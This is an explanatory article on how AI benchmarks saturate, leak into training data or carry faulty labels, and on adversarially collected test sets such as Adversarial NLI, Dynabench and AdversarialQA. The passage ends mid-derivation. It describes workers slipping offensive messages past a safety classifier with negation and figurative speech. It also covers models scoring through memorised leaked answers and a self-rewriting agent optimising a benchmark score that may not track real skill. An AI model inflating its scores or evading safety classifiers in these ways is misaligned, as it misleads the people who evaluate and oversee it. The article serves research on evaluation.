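# Adversarial and continually refreshed benchmarks as a source of harder tests for AI

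## What a benchmark is for and how it stops working

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. The tasks may be exam questions, sentences to classify or faults in a program to repair. As models improve, benchmarks become too easy, often within a year or two, so researchers have looked for ways to keep producing questions that are hard for the newest models. These methods differ in how much longer they keep a benchmark useful and how much they depend on people with more knowledge than the model.

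Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, distinguish between a task and a benchmark. The task is a skill, such as answering questions about a passage. The benchmark is a particular dataset and metric used to measure that skill, and there is no general way to prove that they measure it well.

A benchmark is scored against an answer key, which contains the recorded correct answers or, for programming problems, the tests that a solution must pass. In the simplest case the score is accuracy, so a model that gets 870 of 1,000 questions right scores 87%. Benchmarks that combine several tasks also average the task scores. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) combined nine English sentence-understanding tasks. Researchers ran a model on the test sentences and uploaded its outputs to a website, which returned a score for each task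 and the unweighted average. That average determined the model's rank on a public leaderboard.

A benchmark score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. If a model's true accuracy is *s* and the benchmark has *n* independent questions, the standard error of the score is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*). For a model with 90% accuracy on 1,000 questions, the standard error is a little under one percentage point. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about 1.3 points if their errors are independent, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

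Developers use benchmark scores to describe finished models and, much earlier, to decide what to build. For example, a developer choosing between two collections of training text may find that training a large model on each would cost too much. The developer instead trains a small model on each, compares the two on a benchmark, and trains the large model on the text that gave the better score. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, tested how often this shortcut picks the right text, using 25 collections and models of 60 million to 1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They measured the ratio of signal (how widely the benchmark spread the models' scores) to noise (how much one model's score varied near the end of its training). That ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of small-scale rankings that held at the larger scale. Neither signal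 nor noise alone predicted that share. A benchmark on which all the scores bunch together is therefore a poor guide for deciding what to build as well as for ranking existing models.

Some systems make the choice entirely by score. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own code. Each new version is tested on a coding benchmark, and versions with higher scores are more likely to be used as the starting point for later ones. Over 80 such steps, the agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repair jobs from real open-source software, rose from 20% to 50%. The design assumes, as the paper openly states, that a higher score means a better programmer. If the benchmark doesn't measure programming ability properly, a system like this will go on improving the wrong thing.

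### Mastered, leaked or wrong

The most familiar way for a benchmark to fail is saturation, when the best models score near the highest attainable mark and researchers can no longer tell them apart. Suppose five new models take a benchmark of 500 school algebra problems and all score between 97% and 98%. Their ranking is mostly due to chance, and a better model could score only slightly higher.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated only if it meets both halves of that definition. If the top models cluster at a low score, they call the benchmark stagnant, because a new kind of model may still score higher. Reaching human level is also distinct from saturation, because two models can both outscore people and still have very different scores. Using an index of how tightly the top five models' scores cluster, the researchers found saturation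 in 29 of 60 language benchmarks.

More questions would help in principle, but the number needed quickly becomes impractical. Bowman and Dahl point out that going from 98% to 98.1% accuracy removes the same fraction of a model's errors as going from 80% to 81%. Reliably detecting the smaller step takes about a hundred times as many questions.

In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast from Epoch AI, a research group that builds and runs benchmarks, Greg Burnham argues that even a benchmark that models master on the day of its release is useful, because it shows what they can now do. That seems right, provided that the score reflects the ability. A saturated benchmark can still show that a model has a skill, even when it can no longer rank the models that have it.

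Contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in a model's training data, also makes a benchmark score weaker evidence of ability. Suppose a benchmark uses 200 history questions that a teacher posted online with their answers, and a developer later collects that page in a web crawl for training data. The resulting model might score 95% on those questions and 70% on 200 new ones by the same teacher.

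In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) deliberately contaminated the training data of dozens of small models. They trained the models from scratch on text that included between zero and 3,162 copies of the test questions from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. Up to about ten copies made little difference to the share of problems solved, but at around a hundred copies, scores jumped. When the team changed only the wording or only the numbers in the problems, the models solved practically none of them, just like models that had never seen the test. The experiment shows that memory alone can produce a high score. It doesn't show how memory and skill mix in a large model, because these models were tiny by current standards and had no mathematical skill to begin with.

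Much larger models now show the same symptom. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test of four public base models, which have only gone through the first, broad stage of training. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often continued with other questions from the same test, word for word and with the correct answers, although none of them was in its input. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 85% of OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Its average score across 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of the four. When the researchers marked every reproduced question wrong, its average fell to 68.6, the lowest. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those questions without relying on memory. But the method also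 misses anything the model memorised and didn't write out.

The same paper distinguishes leaking from a milder practice, in which a developer trains a model on imitations of a benchmark's questions, or tunes it to the answer format, without using the questions themselves. This also raises the model's score more than its ability. Keeping the test secret is a weaker defence against this practice, because the developer only needs to know what sort of questions to expect.

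The remaining failure comes from faulty questions. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions and the answer key is wrong for 50 of them. Someone who solved every question correctly would score 95%. This is the noise ceiling, the highest score a correct solver can get. A model that is right on 90% of the 950 sound questions fails 95 of those and all 50 faulty ones, so about a third of its failures come from errors in the answer key. A better model that is right on 98% of the sound questions fails only 19 of them and the same 50 faulty ones, so nearly three quarters of its failures come from those errors. The same errors account for a larger share of failures as models improve.

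Leaks and faulty questions can occur together and partly hide each other. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports flawed tests or descriptions in 59.4% of 138 problems that one of its models could not solve consistently. OpenAI also found that all three leading models it probed could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem text, for some tasks. A model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that wrongly rejects other correct solutions, so a rising score near the noise ceiling is a reason to suspect leaked answers.

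### Clues in the wording

A benchmark can also reveal its answers even when its key is correct and nothing has leaked. The standard example comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and labels the relation between them. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be either.

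Researchers built SNLI, a large dataset for this task, by showing paid online workers a premise and asking them to write one hypothesis for each label. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the premise "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock."

| Hypothesis | Label | Clue |
| --- | --- | --- |
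| "There are at least three people on a loading dock." | Entailment | Vague number, no mention of sex |
| "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family." | Neutral | An added purpose |
| "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." | Contradiction | The word "not" |

All three labels are right, but many workers used the same few tricks, so the wording of a hypothesis is a clue to its label. Gururangan and colleagues call these accidental patterns annotation artefacts. They trained a simple classifier that was given only the hypothesis, and it chose the correct label for 67% of SNLI, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied texts, it got about 53%. They then split the SNLI test set into the items this classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three models given both the premise and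 the hypothesis scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second.

Some of the clues may have come from the workers' instructions. The example in the SNLI guidelines turned dogs in a field into "animals outdoors", and both words later proved to be signs of entailment. The problem lies in the collection as a whole rather than in any single item, so checking the answer key one question at a time would not find it. A model can therefore come close to mastering a benchmark without the skill it is meant to measure.

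### GLUE and the call for a moving target

Language models outgrew GLUE in little more than a year. *SuperGLUE* (Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI's first GPT model scored 72.8, Google's BERT scored 80.2, and the best system by early July 2019 scored 88.4, above the estimate of 87.1 for people who were not experts. GLUE scores had little room left to rise, but models still had clear weaknesses. The paper also reports results on a small set of items that experts had written for GLUE to probe particular features of language, such as negation. On these, models scored 0.42 on a correlation scale where people averaged 0.80.

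The replacement, SuperGLUE, kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and took the rest from about 30 proposals, leaving out those on which a BERT-based system already did too well. But by 2021, Bowman and Dahl already described all eight of its tasks as effectively saturated.

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, compared this with older benchmarks. Models took about 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST (handwritten digits) and about seven to pass it on ImageNet (photographs). Instead of another fixed test, they proposed a "moving post", in which people write new questions to fool each improved model. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, turned the idea into a public web platform covering several language tasks.

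Bowman and Dahl agreed with the complaint but not with the remedy of collecting examples that current models fail, which they called "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They wanted better-designed ordinary tests, with more careful labels and harder or more numerous questions.

### What a renewable source has to supply

Their objection helps define "renewable". A source of new questions is renewable if it can keep meeting four requirements. The questions have to be harder for current models than the ones they replace. Their recorded answers have to be correct. They have to test the same ability as before, since a benchmark that drifts towards riddles or odd phrasing will lower scores without measuring that ability. Each new batch also has to be affordable, because more will follow.

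Freshness, difficulty and correctness are separate properties of a question, though they are easily confused. A simple sum made up this morning is fresh and has a correct answer, but no current model will struggle with it. A famous olympiad problem from the 1980s may be hard and have a correct answer, but its solution has been on the web for decades. A new question with a wrong answer key is fresh, and good models will keep failing it, so judged by scores alone it looks like the best question in the set. Any method that keeps the questions models fail will therefore collect mistakes along with hard questions. As the calculation with the 50 faulty questions shows, the proportion of mistakes among the questions kept grows as models improve, unless the checking improves too.

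Hard benchmarks are becoming more expensive. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the old recipe as text-only tasks that are easy to grade, that experts can finish in several hours, and that experts do better than AI. It declares this recipe obsolete. Benchmarks that drop any one of these conditions can still be hard, but they take more time and money to make. Tom Adamczewski, who develops benchmarks at Epoch AI, replies in the group's podcast that knowing what AI can do becomes more valuable as AI becomes more powerful, so the benefits may keep pace with the cost. This is a reasonable hope, but more funding may not be enough to produce a correct answer key once the models know more than the experts.

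Researchers have tried four main ways of renewing the supply of test questions. In Nie and colleagues' approach, people write questions while querying a live model and keep those that the model gets wrong and other people confirm. Adversarial filtering starts from a large stock of questions and uses software to remove or replace those that are easy for a chosen model. A live benchmark regularly replaces its old questions with newer ones, which are less likely to have been in a model's training data. On vote-based leaderboards, users put their own questions to two models and vote for the better reply, so no answer key is needed.

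## People writing questions against a live model

Nie and colleagues collected Adversarial NLI in 2019 with workers from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The workers wrote hypotheses meant to defeat a model, called the adversary model, and saw its answer to each one immediately. A worker who noticed that the model often got dates wrong could write more hypotheses about dates.

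### One round of Adversarial NLI

The worker starts with a short passage, the premise, and a target label. In one job from the second round, the passage came from a Wikipedia article on melee weapons and defined them as weapons for hand-to-hand fighting, in contrast with ranged weapons. The target label was contradiction, so the worker had to write a sentence that contradicted the passage but that the model would label as something else.

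The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The model labelled it entailment, perhaps because half the sentence is true and most of its words are in the passage. If the model had labelled it contradiction, the worker would have seen the probability assigned to each label and tried another sentence. Workers had up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten in later rounds. They earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed the checks.

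Two other workers then label each apparent failure, because the mistake may be the writer's rather than the model's. If both agree with the writer, the item counts as a verified failure. If they disagree, a third worker decides. For the melee sentence, one verifier chose contradiction and another chose neutral. The third chose contradiction, so the item stayed in the dataset.

The test set contains only verified failures, balanced across the three labels. Some come from workers whose writing never appears in the training data, which tests whether a model has merely learned particular writers' habits. The training set also includes hypotheses that the model labelled as the writer intended, which nobody checked, and items on which the verifiers overruled the writer. The researchers then trained a new adversary on the enlarged training set and began the next round. Each round consists of collecting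 questions against a model and then updating that model.

### Three rounds in numbers

In the first round, workers wrote questions against BERT, trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. For the second round, the team switched to RoBERTa, a stronger model, and added the first round's questions to its training data. They trained several copies from different random starting points and picked one at random for each try, so that workers could not rely on the quirks of a single copy. The third round used RoBERTa again, now also trained on the second round's questions, and added news, fiction, debate transcripts and how-to articles to the Wikipedia passages.

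| Round | Apparent failures | Verified failures | Share that survived checking | Mean tries | Mean time per verified failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% | 3.4 | 199 s |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% | 6.4 | 355 s |
| 3, all passages | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% | 6.4 | 284 s |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.79% | 6.92% | 47% | 7.4 | 337 s |

Both failure rates are percentages of all hypotheses workers wrote. The surviving share is the second rate divided by the first, so for round 1 it is 18.33/29.68, or about 62%. The Wikipedia row is the fairest comparison with the earlier rounds, which used only Wikipedia.

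Retraining explains only part of the drop in the model's failure rate after round 1. The new adversary, RoBERTa, was also a better model to start with. When trained only on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 47.6% on the first round's test set, on which BERT scored zero by construction, so many of that round's questions were hard for BERT in particular. The higher limit on tries probably also lowered the failure rate, since workers spent more attempts on passages where the model was hard to fool.

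The surviving share fell because the writers' errors declined much less than the model's. In round 1, 11.4% of all hypotheses were apparent failures that the verifiers did not confirm because the worker had written a mistaken or debatable sentence. In round 2 this figure was 8.5%, a drop of about a quarter, while verified failures dropped by more than half. As a result, about half of the apparent failures in round 2 were problems with the question rather than the model.

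Verification also shows only that a few workers agree. In one third-round passage, Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing, and the hypothesis is that he gave some of it. The writer and both verifiers labelled this a contradiction, reading "some" as "not all". A logician would call it entailment, because anyone who gives all of something has given some of it. In another item, the hypothesis is that the film *Toolbox Murders* is both 41 and 15 years old. This counts as entailment because two films have that name, from 1978 and 2004, and the worker was writing in 2019. A model that correctly works out the films' ages today will disagree with the answer key. When an expert reviewed 500 items from each round, 3–4% seemed ambiguous or had a debatable label.

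The writers also still left accidental clues. A RoBERTa model that saw only the hypotheses, and had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI, scored 29–33% on the three test sets. This was no better than guessing among three labels, so the clues in the older datasets didn't help. When it also trained on the Adversarial NLI data, it scored 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%, so the new questions evidently had some clues of their own. In rounds 2 and 3, a RoBERTa model that also read the passages scored only two or three points higher.

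### What a kept question costs

The three rounds show why the method becomes more expensive as models improve. Let c_w be the cost of writing one question and c_v the cost of checking one apparent failure. If the model fails a share p of the questions, it takes 1/p questions on average to get an apparent failure, which costs c_w/p to write and c_v to check. If a share v of the apparent failures survive checking, it takes 1/v of them to get one that the researchers can keep. The cost per kept question is therefore

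c_w/(p·v) + c_v/v.

Suppose writing a question costs 10 cents and checking a failure costs 20 cents. These prices are made up, but p and v can come from the table.

| Round | Questions written per kept question | Cost of writing | Cost of checking | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.5 | $0.55 | $0.32 | $0.87 |
| 2 | 12.4 | $1.24 | $0.41 | $1.65 |
| 3, Wikipedia only | 14.5 | $1.45 | $0.43 | $1.87 |

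The cost more than doubles even if the price of each piece of work stays the same. In practice, Nie and colleagues also paid more for each piece as the rounds became harder.

The formula gives more worrying results for a much better model. Suppose that only 1% of the questions are real failures, while another 8% look like failures because the writer's label is wrong or debatable. Then p is 9% and v is one in nine. Each kept question requires 100 written questions and nine checks, and costs $11.80 at the same prices. The 9% apparent failure rate would seem healthy because it is not far below the third round's 15%, but eight in nine of those failures would come from wrong or debatable labels. These figures also depend on the checkers always being right. If they wrongly confirm just a tenth of the bad items, nearly half of the kept questions will be faulty.

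Kiela and colleagues report that each checked example cost about $0.50 in SNLI, $0.64 in MultiNLI and around $1.00 in Adversarial NLI. They call the higher price a bet that the questions will stay useful for longer. The comparison slightly understates the method's value, because questions that fail to fool the model are still useful for training.

### How the adversary changes the questions

The idea of improving a system by having people attack it came from computer security. In "Build it Break it Fix it" contests, some teams wrote secure programs and others looked for security flaws in them. Ettinger and colleagues adapted the format to language in 2017, with one group of researchers building systems and another writing examples to break them.

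In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety* (2019), Dinan, Humeau and colleagues replaced the researchers with online workers and repeated the cycle. Their model labelled messages as safe or offensive. Workers tried to write messages that the model marked safe but that they considered unacceptable in a friendly conversation with someone they had just met online. After every 1,000 successful messages, the team retrained the model. From the second round on, a message counted only if both the original model and the latest one marked it safe.

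The study also had a control group of workers who wrote offensive messages with no model to beat. Obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the control group's messages, but in only 2.6% of the adversarial messages in round 1 and 1.2% in round 3. Use of the word "not" rose from 2.8% in the control group to 9.8% in round 3. Workers trying to beat the model also turned to figures of speech, such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

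Training on these messages made the model better at handling attacks but slightly worse at the ordinary task. The scores are F1, which combines the share of offensive messages a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On the adversarial test messages from all three rounds, the final model scored 67.6, compared with 41.8 for a model trained on the same number of control messages. On the control group's test messages, the final model scored 83.7 and the control-trained model 88.0. The final model also did worse than the original model on the Wikipedia comments that both had learned from, scoring 78.0 compared with 83.3.

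In both of these projects, the adversary and its training data changed together from round to round, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the adversary's strength. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) ran three separate collections that differed mainly in the adversary. The adversaries were BiDAF, an older and weaker design, then BERT and RoBERTa. All three were trained on SQuAD, a standard dataset for reading comprehension in which a model answers a question by copying text from a passage. The new dataset, AdversarialQA, has 12,000 questions for each adversary.

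Workers highlighted the right answer in the passage, and software compared it with the model's answer using a word-overlap version of F1. A score above 40% counted as a win for the model, so that "New York" would pass when the worker had marked "New York City". For the validation and test sets, three other people then tried to answer each question, and it stayed in if at least one of their answers matched the writer's.

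| Adversary | Attempts that beat it | Questions that someone else could answer | Human F1 on the test set | Longest run of words shared with the passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BiDAF | 59.4% | 88.0% | 78.5 | 2.2 |
| BERT | 47.1% | 85.4% | 76.9 | 2.1 |
| RoBERTa | 44.0% | 82.6% | 73.7 | 2.0 |

In SQuAD itself, the longest run of words a question shares with its passage averages 3.0 words. Models can often find the answer by looking for such matches, and the workers learned to avoid them. They paraphrased more, and wrote more questions that required comparing things, combining several statements or using background knowledge. They also asked less about when something happened and more about why. These changes look like progress towards testing comprehension.

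As the adversary got stronger, people also did worse on the questions that it failed. Some of this must be real difficulty and some is probably ambiguity or error. Bartolo and colleagues acknowledge that the two are hard to separate. Their check was also more lenient than the one in Adversarial NLI, since a question needed only one match out of three to pass. The whole project cost only about $27,000, or 75 cents per question, partly because the 30,000 training questions did not go through this check.

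Questions written against a weaker model were still useful for training a stronger one. After training on SQuAD alone, RoBERTa could not answer a certain set of questions. After further training on questions written against BiDAF, the weaker model, it scored 39.9 F1 on that set. Training instead on questions written against RoBERTa itself gave only a slightly higher score, 41.0.

### Dynabench and the objections to it

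Facebook launched Dynabench in September 2020 to make this kind of collection routine. Anyone could type an example on its website, see a model's answer and the words that most influenced it, and have other people check apparent failures. It began with four tasks: natural language inference, reading comprehension, judging whether a text is positive or negative, and detecting hate speech.

Kiela and colleagues answered the main objections, with varying success. One objection is that people trying to fool a model write strange questions that no user would ask, which they accept is a real risk. For the sentiment task, they had some workers edit a sentence from a real review instead of writing one from scratch, and the edited sentences were more varied. They also recommend mixing in ordinary questions so that a benchmark covers both typical and difficult cases.

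Another objection is that progress might go in circles. Workers could concentrate on one weakness until the next model fixes it, but that model could get worse at questions from an earlier round. Kiela and colleagues suggest testing every model on all the rounds, as programmers keep old software tests after writing new ones. This would at least detect the problem. Three or four rounds are too few to show how common it is, but a later experiment ran for twenty.

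The objection about future models is harder to answer, as they acknowledge. Nobody can test questions against a model that doesn't exist yet, so the questions may be hard only for the kinds of model people wrote them against. Using several different models at once reduces this risk, so for a fourth round of natural language inference they started collecting questions against two models with different designs.

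Scores from different years are also hard to compare when a benchmark keeps changing. *Dynabench* replies that machine translation contests already publish a new test each year, and researchers know not to compare a 2014 score with one from 2016. That is fair, but it gives up one of the main uses of a benchmark, measuring progress over time. *Dynaboard*, an addition to the platform, offered a better solution by having developers submit the model itself instead of its answers, so that the platform could run old models on new questions.

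The last difficulty is free-form writing, because software can detect a wrong label more easily than a bad summary. Kiela and colleagues suggest turning writing tasks into multiple choice or asking the worker to judge the output.

Automatic scoring caused trouble even on reading comprehension. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), who all had postgraduate training in linguistics or language processing, wrote 100 questions on Dynabench against one of the best models of the time. The platform correctly recorded 45 questions as fooling the model and 43 as not fooling it, but misclassified the other 12. In one case, the right answer was "A sequel to Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy" and the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy". That is a different film, but the platform marked the answer correct because enough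 of the words overlapped.

The linguists learned to exploit the model's tendency to give short answers. They asked for the "full location" of a television plot and won when the model gave only part of the phrase. That answer formally counts as a failure, but the question mostly tests how much of a phrase the model copies. They considered many of their successful questions unnatural.

Expert linguists found errors at a rate close to the 44% that ordinary online workers had achieved against RoBERTa, although the linguists faced a stronger model. Kiela and colleagues had expected them to do much better than the workers. The linguists were also slow, needing about 26 minutes for each success when working alone, whereas Bartolo's workers had taken about 11 minutes for a batch of up to five. Working in pairs or threes took even more of each person's time per success. The linguists' solo success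 rate rose from session to session, from zero to 61%, so practice seems to help.

In September 2021, Facebook AI (2021) opened Dynabench to other researchers' projects through a tool called Dynatask. A researcher writes a short configuration file, and the software uses it to build the web pages and set up the models (*Dynatask*, 2022). MLCommons, an industry consortium best known for its tests of computer hardware, later took over Dynabench. By then the platform had more than 1,800 registered users and over 500,000 examples.

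The consortium wanted the platform to host a wider range of contests, including some on the quality of datasets. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) describes one later use, a contest in which teams trained language models on amounts of text closer to what a child encounters and all submitted their models through Dynabench. The platform hosted leaderboards, but nobody wrote questions to fool the models. The software stayed in use after its original purpose ended, but it did not turn Adversarial NLI into a test that keeps getting harder. Researchers who use the benchmark in late 2026 still use the three rounds from 2019.

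### How current models score

Those three rounds are still surprisingly hard. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six base models on the third round, the largest being Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. None scored above 70%, even with solved examples in the prompt. On MultiNLI, by contrast, the same Llama model had little room to improve. The team examined 40 of its supposed errors, and in all of them the right label was at least partly a matter of interpretation.

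Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, report newer scores, averaged over the three rounds.

| Model | Accuracy on Adversarial NLI |
| --- | --- |
| Grok 4.7, with reasoning | 77.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.4% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.7% |
| RoBERTa from 2019, trained on the benchmark | 56.1% |

All the models except Grok had to answer without reasoning first, which probably explains some of the low scores. Grok answered only the first 400 items of each task, so its small lead over Qwen may be luck. None of these is among the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better. Developers seldom publish a score, and Madaan and colleagues found that GPT-3 was the only major language model whose release paper included one.

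The same study offers good evidence that writing questions against a model removed many of the old shortcuts. The researchers deleted every noun from the test items, which often leaves a person too little information to answer. Models that answered directly still kept 36–72% of their advantage over guessing on MultiNLI, but only 14–29% on Adversarial NLI. The workers had been trying to fool BERT and RoBERTa, but the difference also appears in models seven years newer.

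Leaked questions do not seem to explain the scores. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis searched the public training data for an earlier version of OLMo, an open model. They found text from more than 70% of the passages in the first two rounds, which is unsurprising because those passages come from Wikipedia, but from only 1–4% of the longer hypotheses. Madaan and colleagues also found that overlapping text gave almost no gain to two models they trained themselves. Neither check would detect a reworded copy of a question.

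AdversarialQA also remains difficult for smaller models. *The ROI of Small Examples* (Perez, Gabín and Parapar, 2026) tested six open models on it. The best, Google's Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 68.5 with 48 solved examples in its prompt, while people had scored between 73.7 and 78.5 on the three test sets.

It is less clear how much higher a model could score on Adversarial NLI. If only the 3–4% of items that the expert flagged are faulty, the noise ceiling is about 96%, and a model scoring 78% could still improve considerably. But individual verifiers agreed with the writers' labels only 84–86% of the time. Some of the remaining failures are probably like the item about Greg, which a model can get wrong by reading "some" as a logician would.

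## What happens when the rounds are repeated

Writing questions against a live model keeps producing harder tests only if the model improves between rounds. If retraining doesn't fix its weaknesses, the writers can reuse their old tricks, and the new questions will be no harder than the previous ones. Adversarial NLI stopped after three rounds, too few to show whether the questions would keep getting harder. Since then, researchers have run a controlled experiment with one round and another with twenty, and have worked out mathematically how much any number of rounds could achieve.

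Both experiments judged the questions by training models on them and testing the results.

### One round with random assignment

Besides involving a model, an adversarial dataset usually differs from an ordinary one in who wrote it, which texts it covers and how much the writers were paid. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed most of these differences by randomly assigning online workers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions with no model. All three groups worked from the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages, writing five questions per passage and marking the answers. Everyone earned 75 cents per passage, and workers facing a model earned another 15 cents for each question it got wrong. The study took seven months, cost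 about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each from the same passages. If two of the five questions written against BERT for a passage had fooled it, those two went into the first set. Two picked at random from the same five went into the second, and two picked at random from the ordinary questions about that passage went into the third.

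The table gives some of RoBERTa's results. Each number is the percentage of test questions on which the model's answer exactly matched the answer key.

| Test questions | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions from the BERT group | Trained on ordinary questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdversarialQA, written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
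| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| BioASQ (biomedical) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |

RoBERTa did well on other adversarial questions after training on questions that had fooled BERT. But on 11 of 12 outside datasets, it did better after training on ordinary data. The exception was DROP, whose creators had also collected their questions against a model. DROP tests numerical reasoning, and the workers trying to fool BERT had written more questions of that kind.

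The middle column is the most informative. Training on random questions from the BERT group gave better results on all 12 outside datasets than training on the questions that had fooled BERT. Keeping only the questions that fooled BERT seems to have narrowed the data. For example, BERT was apparently good at finding dates, so fewer questions about them were kept. Of 1,130 ordinary validation questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 103 of the random questions from the BERT group and 50 of those that fooled it. Wrong answers in the key probably also hurt the results, since checkers looked at only about a fifth of the questions.

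### Twenty rounds on ten passages

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that one round was too short a trial. To make twenty rounds feasible, they used only ten passages, taken from old books on subjects such as the physics of sound, yellow fever and Michael Faraday's family. They also reduced the three labels of natural language inference to two, entailment and non-entailment.

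In every round, separate groups of workers wrote 550 hypotheses under each of three conditions: with no model, against a RoBERTa model that stayed the same throughout, and against a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after each round. The researchers kept a hypothesis if three checkers agreed on its label or, when they disagreed, if four out of five did. Each round took about a day.

The retrained model became harder to fool over the rounds, while workers facing the fixed model succeeded about as often at the end as at the beginning. Hypotheses written against the retrained model also became steadily more complex grammatically, but those in the other two conditions did not. In round 20, a worker without a model wrote that Faraday's mother was named Margaret, while a worker facing the retrained model wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which requires counting.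 So retraining stopped old tricks from working and pushed workers to write harder sentences.

To compare the three collections, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new hypotheses about the same passages without using a model. They dropped 21 because too few people chose the intended label. People averaged 93.2% on the rest.

For the first four rounds, the ordinary hypotheses produced the most accurate model. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial hypotheses kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on hypotheses written against the retrained model made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary hypotheses. It reached 84.4% accuracy, which implies roughly 79% for the model trained on ordinary hypotheses. The model trained on hypotheses written against the fixed model scored between the two.

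The benefit also carried over to ALBERT, a newer model that nobody had been trying to fool. It scored 83.1% after training on the ordinary hypotheses, 84.6% with those written against the fixed model, and 85.8% with those written against the retrained one. This somewhat eases the worry that adversarial questions are hard only for the model people wrote them against.

Each adversarial example cost about twice as much as an ordinary one. Wallace and colleagues still consider the adversarial examples better value, because accuracy with ordinary data had nearly stopped rising, so buying twice as many ordinary examples would have improved it little.

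The two studies mostly agree, although Kaushik and colleagues' result looks like the opposite. In both, ordinary data did better at first. Wallace and colleagues also trained on every hypothesis that passed the checks, whether or not it had fooled the model, so their data was similar to the more successful of Kaushik's two adversarial sets. Neither study found a general improvement on outside tests. When Wallace and colleagues tried their final models on MultiNLI and on HANS, a test designed to catch models that rely on matching words, all three scored about the same as the model they had started from. The models had trained on around 700 examples for each of ten passages, and most of what they learned was specific to those passages.

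The experiment stopped at 20 rounds because accuracy on the validation data was levelling off, with the best model still nine points below people. It can't show whether the levelling off was temporary or a limit of the method.

### A mathematical model of the rounds

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, asked what the procedure could achieve under ideal conditions. They use "dynamic benchmark" to mean one that grows by collecting the failures of successive models. Later writers also use the term for something different. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025), for instance, uses it for test sets that researchers alter to avoid contamination. The theorems below do not apply to those test sets.

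The model assumes a fixed population of questions, each with a correct answer. It also assumes that, given any weighted mixture of these questions, developers can train a classifier that gets at most a share ε of the mixture wrong, but can't count on doing better.

1. Developers train a first classifier on the starting data.
2. Writers find all the questions in the population that it gets wrong.
3. The organisers mix these errors with the starting data, half and half, and developers train a second classifier on the mixture.
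4. Writers find the second classifier's errors, and the organisers mix the starting data and both batches of errors in equal thirds. The cycle continues in this way.
5. At the end, all the classifiers vote on each question, and the majority answer counts.

The aim is to get the vote's error rate well below ε. Even at an error rate of 5%, the questions answered wrongly might include the ones that matter most in practice.

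If learning is perfect (ε = 0), three rounds are enough even when the starting data leave out part of the population. Each classifier correctly answers every question that an earlier one got wrong, so no two share a mistake and at least two of the three are right on any question.

Now let ε = 0.1, and suppose that the starting data match the population. The first classifier gets at most 10% of the questions wrong. The second must keep its total error on a half-and-half mixture to 10%, so it could get up to 20% of either half wrong. The third trains on equal thirds and could get up to 30% of any one of them wrong. The vote fails only where at least two classifiers fail together:

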